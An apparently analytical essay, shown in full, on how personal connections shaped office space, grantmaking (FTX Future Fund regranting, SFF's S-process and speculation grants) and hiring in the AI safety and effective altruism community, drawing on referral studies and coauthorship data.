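*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) lists the offices' main costs: $70,000 a month for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, and about $5,000 for contractors. Lightcone's staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year, bringing the total to about $116,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year.

Lightcone rented the rooms from WeWork, which provides furnished offices at short notice, because it wanted to find out quickly whether people would use them. The offices were running within three weeks, and Lightcone didn't have to negotiate a one- or two-year lease. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, an extra $23,000 or so a month, or roughly $420,000 over a year and a half. Some of this paid for flexibility, because Lightcone then spent about a year looking for a permanent home and wanted to be able to leave within two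 months.

Lightcone opened its office quickly because it could pay WeWork for the rooms, not because of friendship. Its funders had to trust it with the money, but WeWork would have rented to anyone who could pay, so a stranger with the same budget could have opened an office just as fast.

Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and partygoers. Fewer used them regularly, but at least 100 had more or less permanent access, so the offices cost up to about $1,200 a month for each of them. Habryka thought that guests, who weren't in the keycard records, added another 30 to 50% to the number of visitors. Three organizations had their main offices there: AI Impacts, the research group FAR and the start-up Encultured. Participants in SERI MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, also came for two and a half months at a time.

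These organizations show that the offices were a useful workplace, but not that the offices brought any founders together, since existing teams also need somewhere to work.

### Few new projects among new acquaintances

Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, was disappointed by how little people there did for each other. He thought few new projects had come out of collaborations in the space, "other than between people who already had a long history".

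Lightcone invited members whose work on existential risk the team respected, along with people in good standing in the wider movement, such as widely read researchers and those with major grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX. It kept out people who had lied or broken other important norms. The members therefore had similar goals and some evidence of each other's ability, and many had access to money. If these conditions and regular lunches together were enough for people to form founding teams, several teams should have formed at the offices.

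An invented example shows how strong the pattern Pace observed could be. Suppose there are a hundred regular users, and each has a long history with ten of the others. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 500 (about a tenth) are old acquaintances and 4,450 are newer ones. If old acquaintances start eight out of ten projects, a given pair of them is about 36 times as likely to start a project as a given pair of newer acquaintances.

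Pace did not publish a count of projects, so the ratio is unknown. He was also explaining why he wanted to stop running the offices, and might have remembered the disappointments best. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other people and learned of several good effects he hadn't known about, so he could have missed some new projects too. He mentioned exceptions to the general lack of shared effort, including a series of math talks and the teams working on shard theory, an approach to understanding how AI systems acquire values.

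The Lightcone offices may also have closed too soon for their members to start organizations together. They closed in March 2023, after Habryka had lost confidence in the wider community, so the first members had known each other there for about 19 months. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI seven years after the first of them had moved into the Glen Park house. On that timeline, people who met at Lightcone in 2021 might have been ready to start something together in 2028. Pace suspected that an office covered too little of people's lives, because they did much of their socializing elsewhere. He would have preferred short workshops to get to know people, followed by a larger investment in a few of them.

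It is also unclear whether a long shared history builds trust. If it does, a funder who wants more organizations could pay for houses and retreats and wait. But people who worked badly together in 2015 had mostly stopped by 2021, so the pairs with a long history may only be the ones who suited each other from the start. In that case, bringing more people together would help only by creating more chances to find a good match, and most of the pairings would fail.

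Both explanations count against the idea that proximity alone made the network productive. They could also apply to old colleagues who were never close friends. Pace wrote of a long history, which could mean years of sharing a house or working on the same research team. Several of Anthropic's founders had done both.

### The groups that started nothing

The detailed accounts of the Glen Park house date from 2026, when Anthropic had become one of the most valuable companies in the world. By the time it went public that November, reporters had good reason to find out who had lived with whom, and they recorded details as small as the recipe for the Power Smoothie, a blueberry and kale drink that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had devised. The Bay Area had many other shared houses, but nobody publishes histories of the ones whose residents talked about starting an organization and never did.

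Studying only successful organizations can make friendship look important when it makes no difference. If 80 groups of friends and 20 groups of near-strangers each try to start an organization, and one in ten of each kind succeeds, friends will be behind eight of the ten successes. To learn whether friendship helped, a researcher would also have to know about the 90 groups that failed. The Lightcone Offices are useful evidence partly because they avoid some of this problem. Lightcone chose the members before anyone knew what they would start, and its leaders described the results while shutting the offices down.

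Friends and relatives also start companies in other fields. Two brothers founded Stripe, where Daniela Amodei met Brockman. If founders everywhere rely on people they already know, friendships in AI safety may have been necessary for organizations like Anthropic without making the field unusually fast. Showing an advantage would require evidence that its founders relied on friends more than other founders did, or that their friendships saved more time.

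Anthropic's growth is also an awkward measure of success for an organization concerned with safety. Habryka worried in 2023 that Anthropic's plan depended heavily on trusting its leaders, and that without such trust the company only added another competitor to an arms race. He said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than that of FTX's. The founders had known each other for years, but others in the community did not necessarily know them as well, even Habryka, who ran one of the community's main offices.

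A fairer test would include every group that tried to start an AI safety organization, and record how long its members had known each other and whether it succeeded. Funders are best placed to list these groups because they also hear from ones that never get started.

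## How did funders move money on personal judgement?

In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave 21 people budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars each and asked them to find projects worth funding. When a fund wants to give away $100 million in a year, its few employees know only a small share of the people who might use the money well. The Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) both dealt with this problem by giving well-connected outsiders a say over grants.

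### Regranting at the Future Fund

Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgment. As the FTX Future Fund (2022) described it at launch, a regrantor found a project, dealt with the person running it and recommended a grant. The fund's staff then screened the recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable status, and paid the money. They were less likely to approve grants to organizations that EA funders already supported, because they wanted to find new ones. The fund paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants.

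By May, critics suspected that the fund was approving grants with hardly any scrutiny. Beckstead (2022) replied for the fund in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that several people handled a typical grant. One staff member looked for red flags and, where necessary, asked colleagues about legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other EA funders and harm to the community. Technical experts reviewed some grants. A second staff member had to endorse each grant, and someone else gave independent final approval. For regrants, the staff focused on avoiding harm and made only optional suggestions about the rest.

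The fund therefore kept the checks that protected other people from a bad grant, and relied on the regrantor to judge whether the project was good. This makes some sense, because a regrantor who knows a researcher well can judge her work better than a busy employee can, but has less reason to worry about a scandal that would hurt the whole field.

In April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial. It also signed up at least 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budgets but could suggest grants, and it gave their suggestions some deference. The fund assigned people to the two roles partly at random, hoping this would be fairer and prevent quarrels.

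In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) published its results so far.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 | 15, worth $5 million |
| Projects the staff found | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1, worth $5 million |

More than half of the money went to projects that a handful of employees had found themselves, including $2 million for Lightcone. Regranting spread decisions among more people, but over half of the regrantors had made no grants. Eleven large regrants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million regranted. The 110 grants of less than $50,000 totaled only about $2 million, and many went to students and people changing careers.

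The fund usually approved a regrant within 72 hours. Its best example of why speed mattered was Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor came across the paper, contacted him and recommended a grant for him to work full time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, before Leach had answered a law firm's job offer, which he then turned down.

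The deadline was real, and a slower fund might well have lost Leach. But the regrantor found him through his paper, and the fund's account mentions no earlier acquaintance. A trusted person with a budget and a quick approval process were enough, so the case supports regranting but isn't evidence that friendship mattered.

The 72 hours also start only when the recommendation arrives, so they exclude the time the regrantor spent finding the project and talking to its leader. If the two had known each other for years, the regrantor had done most of the checking before sending the recommendation. The fund gave 72 hours as its usual time and, apart from the 24 hours for Leach's grant, did not publish times for individual grants.

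### What the open call added

Anyone could apply to the open call, which ran for three weeks from February 28. The fund received more than 1,700 applications, had two people review each, and funded 4%. It decided on a large majority within about two weeks and needed longer for about 12%, which were complex, late, large or in unfamiliar fields.

A stranger typically waited about two weeks for an answer, while a regrantor's candidate waited three days. The longer wait could lead someone like Leach to take another job, but it would rarely matter to a year-long project.

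The staff noticed the difference more in their own workload. They estimated that regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar, because the open call left them debating borderline cases. First reviewers gave one in five applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund still rejected 82% of those. But the staff's estimate excludes the hours of the regrantors, who had taken on much of the work.

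The fund had hoped the open call would attract founders from neighboring circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but it attracted few. Most of the applications it liked came from people who were already working on its causes or belonged to the EA community.

The network may already have contained most of the people worth funding, but readers of the update offered another explanation. Three weeks is not long for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in EA to work out a fundable plan, and one reader connected to both EA and the cryptocurrency world had not heard of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline. The results may therefore reflect how far news of the fund spread in three weeks. The experiment also led to at least one AI safety grant that the fund might otherwise have missed, which gave Lionel Levine, a Cornell professor, $1.5 million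 to work with students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

The fund said in the update that it would not have known about most of the projects regrantors recommended. Had it known about them, it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. By that estimate, regrantors contributed mainly by finding the projects for roughly $25 million of the grants, and their endorsement was decisive for only about $6 million.

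The staff who designed the program made this estimate within months of starting it, too early to know how the grants would turn out. They had planned a fuller review for the autumn, but FTX went bankrupt in November.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF asks a small group of evaluators for their judgments and combines them with software. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and the researcher Andrew Critch developed the method together. The "S" stands for "simulation". A typical round has these steps:

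1. The funders choose the evaluators, usually six, whom SFF calls recommenders.
2. For each applicant, every evaluator enters how valuable the first dollar would be, how many dollars the applicant could use, and how the value of a further dollar falls in between.
3. The software takes turns on the evaluators' behalf. On each turn it gives a small sum to the applicant for whom that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
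4. The evaluators look at the provisional result, vote on what to discuss, meet, and change their figures. They repeat this until the end of the last meeting.
5. The funders decide how much money each evaluator's figures should direct. They have the final say and can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Tom, take turns directing $50,000 until each has directed $100,000. There are three applicants: a research group, a summer school and a newsletter. Ruth rates the value of the first dollar to each at 10, 8 and 0, and Tom rates it at 9, 0 and 6. Both think the value of another dollar to an applicant falls steadily, reaching zero once the applicant has $200,000, so each $50,000 from either evaluator lowers it by a quarter of its starting level.

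| Turn | Research group | Summer school | Newsletter | Who gets $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Ruth | 10 | 8 | 0 | Research group |
| 2, Tom | 6.75 | 0 | 6 | Research group |
| 3, Ruth | 5 | 8 | 0 | Summer school |
| 4, Tom | 4.5 | 0 | 6 | Newsletter |

The research group ends up with $100,000, and the school and the newsletter with $50,000 each. Then the evaluators meet, and Tom learns that the research group has found another donor and lowers his rating from 9 to 5. When the software runs again, the research group and the school get $50,000 each and the newsletter gets $100,000. Ruth thinks the newsletter is worthless, but its grant has doubled because Tom lowered his rating of the research group.

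An ordinary committee might have averaged the two sets of ratings and given the research group $150,000, the school $50,000 and the newsletter nothing. The S-process protects a project that one person believes in, and SFF says it generally favors such projects over ones that everybody mildly likes. This suits a young field, where a good idea may at first convince only one person. It also lets one enthusiast fund something the other evaluators consider harmful.

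The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since made such disagreements visible. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks recommendations that evaluators wished to disown publicly. Ovelle Bio, a company recommended for $667,000, has two such marks. The same round included a simulated evaluator that used everyone's average ratings, but it directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, so individual enthusiasm still determined where most of the money went.

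The process has grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* put the late 2019 round at about $2 million, while SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million in connection with the 2025 round. A full round is slow, taking about six to eight months by the estimate in the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Personal judgment saves little time when six people have to read the same applications, wait for one another's opinions and meet several times.

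### When an evaluator knows the applicant

An evaluator in the late 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, later described how the group handled conflicts of interest. The evaluators looked through the list of applicants and declared their ties. They voted on each declared conflict at the first meeting, and on any new ones as they came up. An evaluator with a conflict could not direct money to that applicant and could join the discussion only to answer questions about it.

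Recusal hurts an applicant less here than it would on an ordinary committee, because one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get it funded and another can often step in. Still, when the group recused this evaluator from Lightcone's application, he believed Lightcone lost a substantial sum that he would otherwise have given it. He was not sure the recusal was necessary. Habryka, who ran Lightcone and had helped design the process, was also an evaluator in that round, and the rules would have barred him from funding Lightcone too.

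The conflict-of-interest rules caught close ties, but looser ones still helped applicants because the evaluators had far too little time to investigate everyone. An applicant did much better if an evaluator knew her, or trusted someone who did. In the same participant's view, some organizations received six- or seven-figure grants with remarkably little investigation, and evaluators often relied on old impressions instead of doing new research. He advised applicants to associate with insiders while avoiding a clear conflict of interest.

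An evaluator's close friend therefore lost that evaluator's support, while a friend of a friend could benefit from a good word without losing any support. This is hard to avoid, because the field was so small that a rule excluding every acquaintance would have left few people able to judge the applications.

### Speculation grants

SFF also has a faster route, the speculation grant. A single trusted individual, whom SFF calls a speculator, can recommend one between regular rounds without waiting for a committee.

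The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteer speculators and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A later SFF post put the combined budget at about $10 million for the same number of speculators. By 2026 there were about 40 speculators with about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The average budget per speculator has thus risen from about $200,000 to $500,000. Tallinn pays for all of it. Eighteen speculators have let SFF publish their names, including Yudkowsky, Habryka, Critch and David Krueger.

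The first grants reflected a wide range of personal interests. Two grants totaling $340,000 went to the Language Model Safety Fund, but speculators also supported a math circle in Eugene, Oregon, and a charity in Ghana. SFF warned that the grants were individuals' choices and might not match its own long-term aims.

A speculator's budget grows or shrinks according to what the evaluators in the next S-process round think of her grants. No money passes through her hands. The budget is an entry in a spreadsheet that records how far SFF plans to follow her suggestions. After each round it changes as follows:

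new budget = B − g + v × (S / T)

B is her old budget and g is the grant. v is the value of the grant, based on the evaluators' figures and measured against the best use of a dollar in that round, so it can't exceed g. T is the sum of v for all the speculation grants under review. S is the amount Tallinn decides to put back into speculators' budgets.

In SFF's example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The evaluators later value it at $33,000. Tallinn has chosen to put back three times the total value of all the grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If the evaluators had valued the grant at $10,000, she would have received $30,000 and her budget would have fallen to $180,000. Her budget would have stayed at $200,000 if they had valued the grant at about $16,700.

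This gives speculators a reason to choose carefully even when they are recommending a grant to a friend. But a few evaluators judge their choices some months later, which may be well before anyone can tell whether the grant achieved anything. A speculator who can predict the evaluators' opinions will do well even if those opinions turn out to be wrong. Five of the nine evaluators named for the 2025 round are also on the public list of speculators. The software ignores a speculator's own ratings when it values her grants, but it still counts her colleagues' ratings.

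A reader of SFF's post pointed out another weakness. Suppose a $50,000 grant has a 10% chance of looking so good that it adds $600,000 to the speculator's budget, and would otherwise do serious harm. On average it adds $60,000, more than the $50,000 granted, so a speculator who wants a larger budget should recommend it. If the formula can't assign a value below zero, a harmful grant reduces her budget no more than a useless one.

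The 2025 results give some idea of how often evaluators disagree with speculators. Speculators had already paid $6.74 million to organizations on the final list, and $590,000 of that, about 9%, exceeded what the evaluators thought those organizations should get. All of the excess went to seven organizations. The 9% figure excludes any grants to applicants who later received no recommendation, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher.

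Individual disagreements can be much larger. In the second half of 2023, speculators gave $885,000 to SERI MATS, the mentoring program that had used Lightcone's offices, while the evaluators recommended only $48,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators took into account another $298,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program that Tallinn also funded, but the two amounts together were less than half of what the speculators gave.

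Speculation grants are quick in principle, but SFF has published little about how long they take in practice. The table compares the times the two funds gave.

| Type of grant | Stated time | Period covered | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrant | Usually within 72 hours | Recommendation to approval | The fund's summary of its own practice |
| Future Fund open call | About two weeks for a large majority | Application to decision | The fund's summary, with 12% taking longer |
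| Speculation grant | One week at the earliest | Request to decision | A possibility, with no fixed time limit |
| Speculation grant | Within a month for most | Approval to payment | SFF's summary of its own practice |
| S-process grant | Six to eight months | The whole round | SFF's estimate |

SFF gives no typical figure for the wait that matters most to speculation grant applicants, the time from request to decision. Applicants also save no paperwork, because they have to fill in the full S-process application.

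An applicant now needs a speculation grant from one of about 40 people to be sure that the S-process evaluators will consider her. Evaluators can add an application themselves but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million in separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It set April 22 as the deadline for the main round, expected to announce recommendations in September and planned to pay by the end of the year.

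### Funding people one knows

Critics object that people with budgets will fund their friends. The Future Fund let regrantors fund acquaintances if they disclosed any conflict of interest, but said it might reject a grant if the tie made it uncomfortable. It explained this when it announced regranting, after a donor who made his own AI safety grants asked whether its conflict-of-interest rules would stop regrantors from funding people they knew. He had found several of his most promising grants through personal connections and would have lost them under such a rule. The fund considered a diverse network part of what made a good regrantor.

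This reply assumes that regrantors have local knowledge that a large funder lacks. A large funder hears about established organizations and people who write good applications, but not about a capable student who has never asked for money. Her housemate or tutor may know her well. If regrantors couldn't fund acquaintances, they couldn't use much of the information the fund chose them for. The Future Fund's finding that it wouldn't have known about most regrants partly supports this argument. Regranting certainly reached beyond the staff's own acquaintances, but the finding doesn't show that it reached far beyond the network, because a project unknown to the staff can still be run by a friend of someone they trust.

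The fund did not publish its regrantors' names, which made the problem worse for people outside. Readers who defended the decision said that applicants would otherwise flood regrantors with requests, tailor projects to their tastes and flatter them at parties. One of these readers still listed nepotism, weak accountability and the effort people would put into socializing in the Bay Area as risks of keeping the names private. He thought the open call had balanced these risks, because anyone could apply to it. By then the fund had closed the open call and had no plans to run another in the next few months, so a stranger with a good idea had to meet one of more than a hundred regrantors without knowing who they were.

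SFF is more open, since anyone can send it an application and many speculators' names are public. Its grant lists include the recipient and the amount but not the speculator who chose the grant. Finding out whether funding friends worked would require knowing which grantees were friends of the person who chose them and comparing their results with those of strangers. Neither fund has published that information.

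## Who was hired through vouching, and who was left out?

Employers in AI safety, like funders, relied on personal knowledge because it made applicants easier to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knows. An unknown applicant, he said, is "literally a random person from the internet" whom he has to vet from scratch.

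Altair was talking about effort and did not claim that the people he knew did better work. Knowing an applicant makes her easier to check, which matters a lot to a small team. It improves the choice only if the person who knows her knows something about how well she would do the job.

### Ways into a job or a program

Some recruitment began with a private approach, as when Greg Brockman tried to recruit two residents of the Glen Park house for OpenAI. An approach like this reaches only people the recruiter has already heard of.

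Other organizers took applications but cared who the applicant's references were. *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2022, drew a reply from someone who had applied to a program that asked for a reference, "preferably" one the head organizer knew. The program turned this applicant down twice. The applicant couldn't tell whether the reference was the reason. They also didn't name the program, so it may have had nothing to do with AI. But they reasonably pointed out that organizers who say they prefer one kind of reference will probably favor the people who can supply it.

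The essay's author thought EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had found a good middle ground. Its form asked for references, and knowing the fund's managers clearly helped, but applicants could succeed without knowing them.

Admission to the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong where many safety researchers publish, also depends on trust. According to Transformer, authors must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on AI alignment for a living isn't enough. Strangers can earn this trust, since members can judge a post without having met its author. But a professor who has published only at conferences has to build a second reputation with a different audience.

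Job seekers also depended on what insiders knew about employers. The job board run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, for a time did not accept unsolicited requests to list vacancies. It began accepting them around the time the essay appeared, and the author corrected the text a week later. The board also listed many jobs at organizations outside effective altruism, which the author counted as evidence against the essay's argument.

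Staff also moved between organizations in the network. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, hired former employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Vouching could explain these hires, but so could ordinary hiring, because experience at any of those organizations would have made an applicant look strong to METR.

### What an endorsement is worth

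A simple calculation shows how much an employer can learn from a friend's endorsement. Suppose 70% of the candidates for a job are suitable. The friend endorses 90% of the suitable candidates and 30% of the unsuitable ones, whom she either misjudges or doesn't want to disappoint. Out of 100 candidates, she endorses 63 of the 70 suitable ones and 9 of the 30 unsuitable ones. A candidate she endorses therefore has an 87.5% chance (63 out of 72) of being suitable.

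The same result follows from a rule that also works for several endorsements:

odds after = odds before × (a / b)

Here a is the share of suitable candidates the voucher endorses, and b is the share of unsuitable candidates the voucher endorses. The odds that a candidate is suitable start at 7 to 3, and each independent endorsement multiplies them by a / b, which is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3.

| What the employer hears | Odds that the candidate is suitable | Chance |
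|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| One endorsement | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| Two independent endorsements | 21 to 1 | About 95% |
| Two endorsements, the second only repeating the first | 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| Two endorsements, with a half chance that the second only repeats the first | About 10 to 1 | About 91% |
| A refusal from a voucher who knows the candidate | 1 to 3 | 25% |

A second voucher adds a lot if she has worked with the candidate directly. If she is only repeating what the first voucher told her, she adds nothing, and an employer who treats her opinion as independent will believe the chance is 95% when it is still 87.5%. This is a particular risk among mutual friends, because the closure that Coleman described lets praise spread as well as warnings about cheats. Five people may come to share one housemate's good opinion without any of them remembering where it came from. An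 employer can reduce the problem by asking each voucher what she has seen the candidate do.

The result also depends on how willing the voucher is to say no. If loyalty leads her to endorse 60% of the unsuitable candidates, her endorsement raises the chance that a candidate is suitable only to about 78%. Endorsements are also less useful for jobs that few people can do. If one candidate in ten is suitable, the original voucher's endorsement raises the chance to 25%, and it takes three independent endorsements to reach 75%. A growing research organization looking for its first experienced manager is in roughly this position.

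Employers can easily misapply the last row of the table by treating all candidates without a recommendation alike. A candidate whom the voucher knows but won't endorse has a 25% chance of being suitable, while a candidate nobody knows has a 70% chance, so employers who make this mistake will turn away many good people.

Suppose a voucher knows half of 200 applicants. If the employer considers only the people she endorses, he will see 63 suitable applicants and miss 77 others, seven of whom she misjudged and 70 of whom she has never met. If he has only one vacancy, he still does well, because his risk of a bad hire falls from 30% to 12.5%. Most of the harm falls on the strangers, and on the field as a whole if one of them would have been the best researcher.

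### What studies of referrals found

The numbers above are invented, but economists have measured how well people recommend each other for jobs. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) describe an experiment in Kolkata. They recruited 561 men door to door for a short paid session of puzzles, which involved arranging colored squares according to logical rules. The session paid 135 rupees, more than the men's median daily income.

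The researchers then offered each man money to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the same task, and assigned the terms at random. Some men would receive a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others would receive 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50, depending on how well the friend did. Before the friends started, the researchers told the men on bonus terms that they would get the full bonus however well the friend did. Any difference between the groups therefore came mainly from whom the men had picked rather than from pressure on the friend during the task.

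About 72% of the men returned with someone. The larger bonus made them 8 percentage points more likely to bring a coworker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. These are big shifts, because with a fixed fee only about one man in seven brought a relative, and slightly fewer brought a coworker. Some men evidently passed over a relative they would otherwise have helped when their own money depended on the result.

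Even so, the larger bonus did not improve the referrals' average score. Only men who had done well at the puzzles brought in better people, and only when offered the larger bonus. In that group, a man who had scored one standard deviation higher (a common measure of the spread in scores) brought a friend who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. With a fixed fee, the relationship almost disappeared.

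Beaman and Magruder also asked the men to predict how many of the four puzzles their friends would solve. The average guess was an optimistic 3.5. Higher guesses went with better results among men who had scored above average, but the other men's guesses did not detectably predict how their friends would do. The friends' age, education, occupation and scores on two standard reasoning tests did not explain the better picks, so the men with above-average scores knew something about their friends that a CV would not have shown.

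The experiment therefore supports vouching only when the voucher is good at the work and has a reason to put the employer's interest ahead of her friend's. An experienced researcher probably meets the first condition when she recommends a former collaborator for a research job, but may not when she recommends her housemate to manage a budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund addresses the second condition by linking a speculator's future budget to how evaluators rate her grants, much like the bonus in Kolkata. Someone who informally recommends a friend for a job risks only her reputation for good judgment.

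A one-off session of puzzles is very different from a research career, though. The men had no continuing relationship with the employer, so they lost nothing by recommending someone useless. The researchers also could not rule out that the weaker men knew fewer able people.

The findings for long-term jobs are somewhat different. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) draws on personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, high-tech and call centers. Referred applicants had similar skills to the others but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred workers produced more patents.

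Patents are the closest measure of research output in these studies. The difference in patents might arise because inventive employees recognize inventive friends, or because they have more of them. The firms did not choose at random whom to hire through referrals, so the records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Most measures showed little difference, so the records are also not evidence that a referral is a sign of higher ability in general.

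Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned which of a grocery chain's stores would introduce referral programs. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals but weaker ones. The programs still cut turnover by 15%, mainly because workers hired without a referral also stayed longer. The best-supported explanation was that employees liked having a say in hiring. A small AI safety organization that hires its staff's friends and keeps its people for years might likewise owe its success to a pleasant workplace but credit its staff's eye for talent.

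Referrals also affect who gets left out. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder's *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* reports a field experiment in Malawi with men and women applying for jobs as surveyors. Referrals put highly skilled women at a systematic disadvantage, because most men recommended other men, and women recommended fewer candidates who qualified. The men knew women they could have recommended. The researchers randomly varied the terms of the referral payments and traced the bias to social incentives, meaning what people stood to gain or lose among their friends.

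This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix vouching by introducing people to each other, because the men in Malawi already knew women they could have recommended. It also shows that a network can exclude people without anyone intending to. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study in AI safety. It would have to compare the later work of people hired through friends with that of people who applied as strangers, and include the rejected applicants.

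### The argument of 2022

The author of *EA is too reliant on personal connections* worked at BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, and warned that the essay drew mostly on experience of that part of EA. It is therefore more relevant to AI safety than its title suggests. It is also frankly tentative. The author called the views weakly held, and was least sure of the claim that EA relied on personal ties more than other communities did, since there was no good way to measure it. In place of data, the essay asked, "How many physicists live in a group house with their NSF grant evaluator?" (The NSF, or National Science Foundation, is a large American public funder of research.)

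The author accepted that employers wanted people who believed in the mission, but thought it was a mistake to assume that only members of the EA community could believe in it. Someone might care a great deal about one organization's work for their own reasons and have no interest in the rest of the movement. The author, for example, shared EA's values but did not belong to its community when hired by BERI.

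Such people may not apply at all. The essay argued that when a community and its cause become hard to tell apart, someone who feels out of place at the parties may decide that the work is not for her either. Members who leave for social reasons may also give up on the cause. A count of rejected applicants would omit both groups.

Several readers defended the existing arrangements. One thought the author underrated shared goals. This reader argued that organizations drift back toward ordinary behavior unless they take care to hire people with the same aims, and that the movement should not accept a higher risk of bad hires to satisfy its critics. The author answered that shared goals were different from personal connections, which employers often used as a rough test for them. A direct test would be whether an applicant had demonstrated that she cared about the mission. The author thought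 this would lead to fewer bad hires than relying on a friend of a friend.

The reader replied that membership was useful in itself, because effective altruists tended to share helpful ways of thinking. The author guessed that about half of this apparent similarity was shared jargon and ways of speaking. An employer loses little by preferring members if they do reason in an unusual and useful way, but if they have mostly picked up a vocabulary, he is selecting people for having spent time with other members. Neither side had evidence beyond experience, but an employer could find out by giving applicants a work test and hiding their names and backgrounds from the markers.

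Another reader, who had dealt with other funders, thought EA relied less on personal connections than most major philanthropy. He said academic funders ask for credentials from elite institutions and reward people who know how to write applications, while in EA, posting something useful on the forum was often enough to get attention and possibly money. He acknowledged that this was only his own experience. The author conceded that he might be right but said the movement should still try to stay open.

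The alternative to vouching is rarely a neutral test of merit, and it leaves out different people than vouching does. A self-taught programmer without a degree might have had a better chance with a LessWrong post than with a university department. A professor in Lagos or Seoul might have found the department easier to join, since she already had the credentials it required and could not drop in on dinners in Berkeley.

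A third reader accepted that EA depended heavily on personal ties but liked the results, because the ties helped people make decisions quickly and with little effort, and find good projects. He cited the Future Fund's disappointing open call as a sign that the movement had tried an alternative and found it worse. The author agreed that this counted against the essay's argument as it applied to grants. The open call is weaker evidence about jobs, since an employer can describe a vacancy precisely and advertise it to people who have never heard of EA.

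Another participant in the discussion had helped found an earlier movement and had been close to its other founders, but was now "an outsider slowly trying to scratch my way in". The earlier movement had had the same problem, and its attempts at reform had sometimes gone wrong by discarding old friendships that nobody could then replace. The outsider therefore recommended adding new ways in and leaving the existing ties alone.

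People were still writing about the subject after the FTX money was gone. A July 2024 post on the experiences of job seekers in EA and an April 2025 post on why experienced professionals fail to get high-impact jobs both linked to the essay. The links suggest continuing concern, but they can't show how many qualified people organizations turned away.

### Did closeness narrow the field's ideas?

If friends recommend people who think as they do, a field may end up with fewer ideas as well as fewer kinds of people. The essay gave two reasons to expect this: people find it harder to notice mistakes in the views of someone they like, and they may keep quiet about the mistakes they do notice to avoid seeming unkind. The author pointed to NegativeNuno, a forum account its owner had created as a separate persona for criticism.

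People hired into the field may also think alike for reasons other than friendship. The ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues describes a path on which an undergraduate joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and chooses a career accordingly. She already shares many of the field's assumptions by the time an employer meets her. An organization that used blind tests to hire strangers from this pool would still get people who had read the same books and shared many of the same assumptions.

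The most data on this question comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms, such as biased systems and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then left out people with only one paper and linked any two authors who had written a paper together, which gave them a network of 4,564 authors.

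In the study, 83.1% of the ties joined two people on the same side. Safety researchers shared 73.5% of their ties with each other, and ethics researchers shared 68.2%. Both figures are lower than the overall one because each tie between the groups is included in both groups' totals. The separation is real, because random pairing between two groups of similar size would put only about half of the ties within a group.

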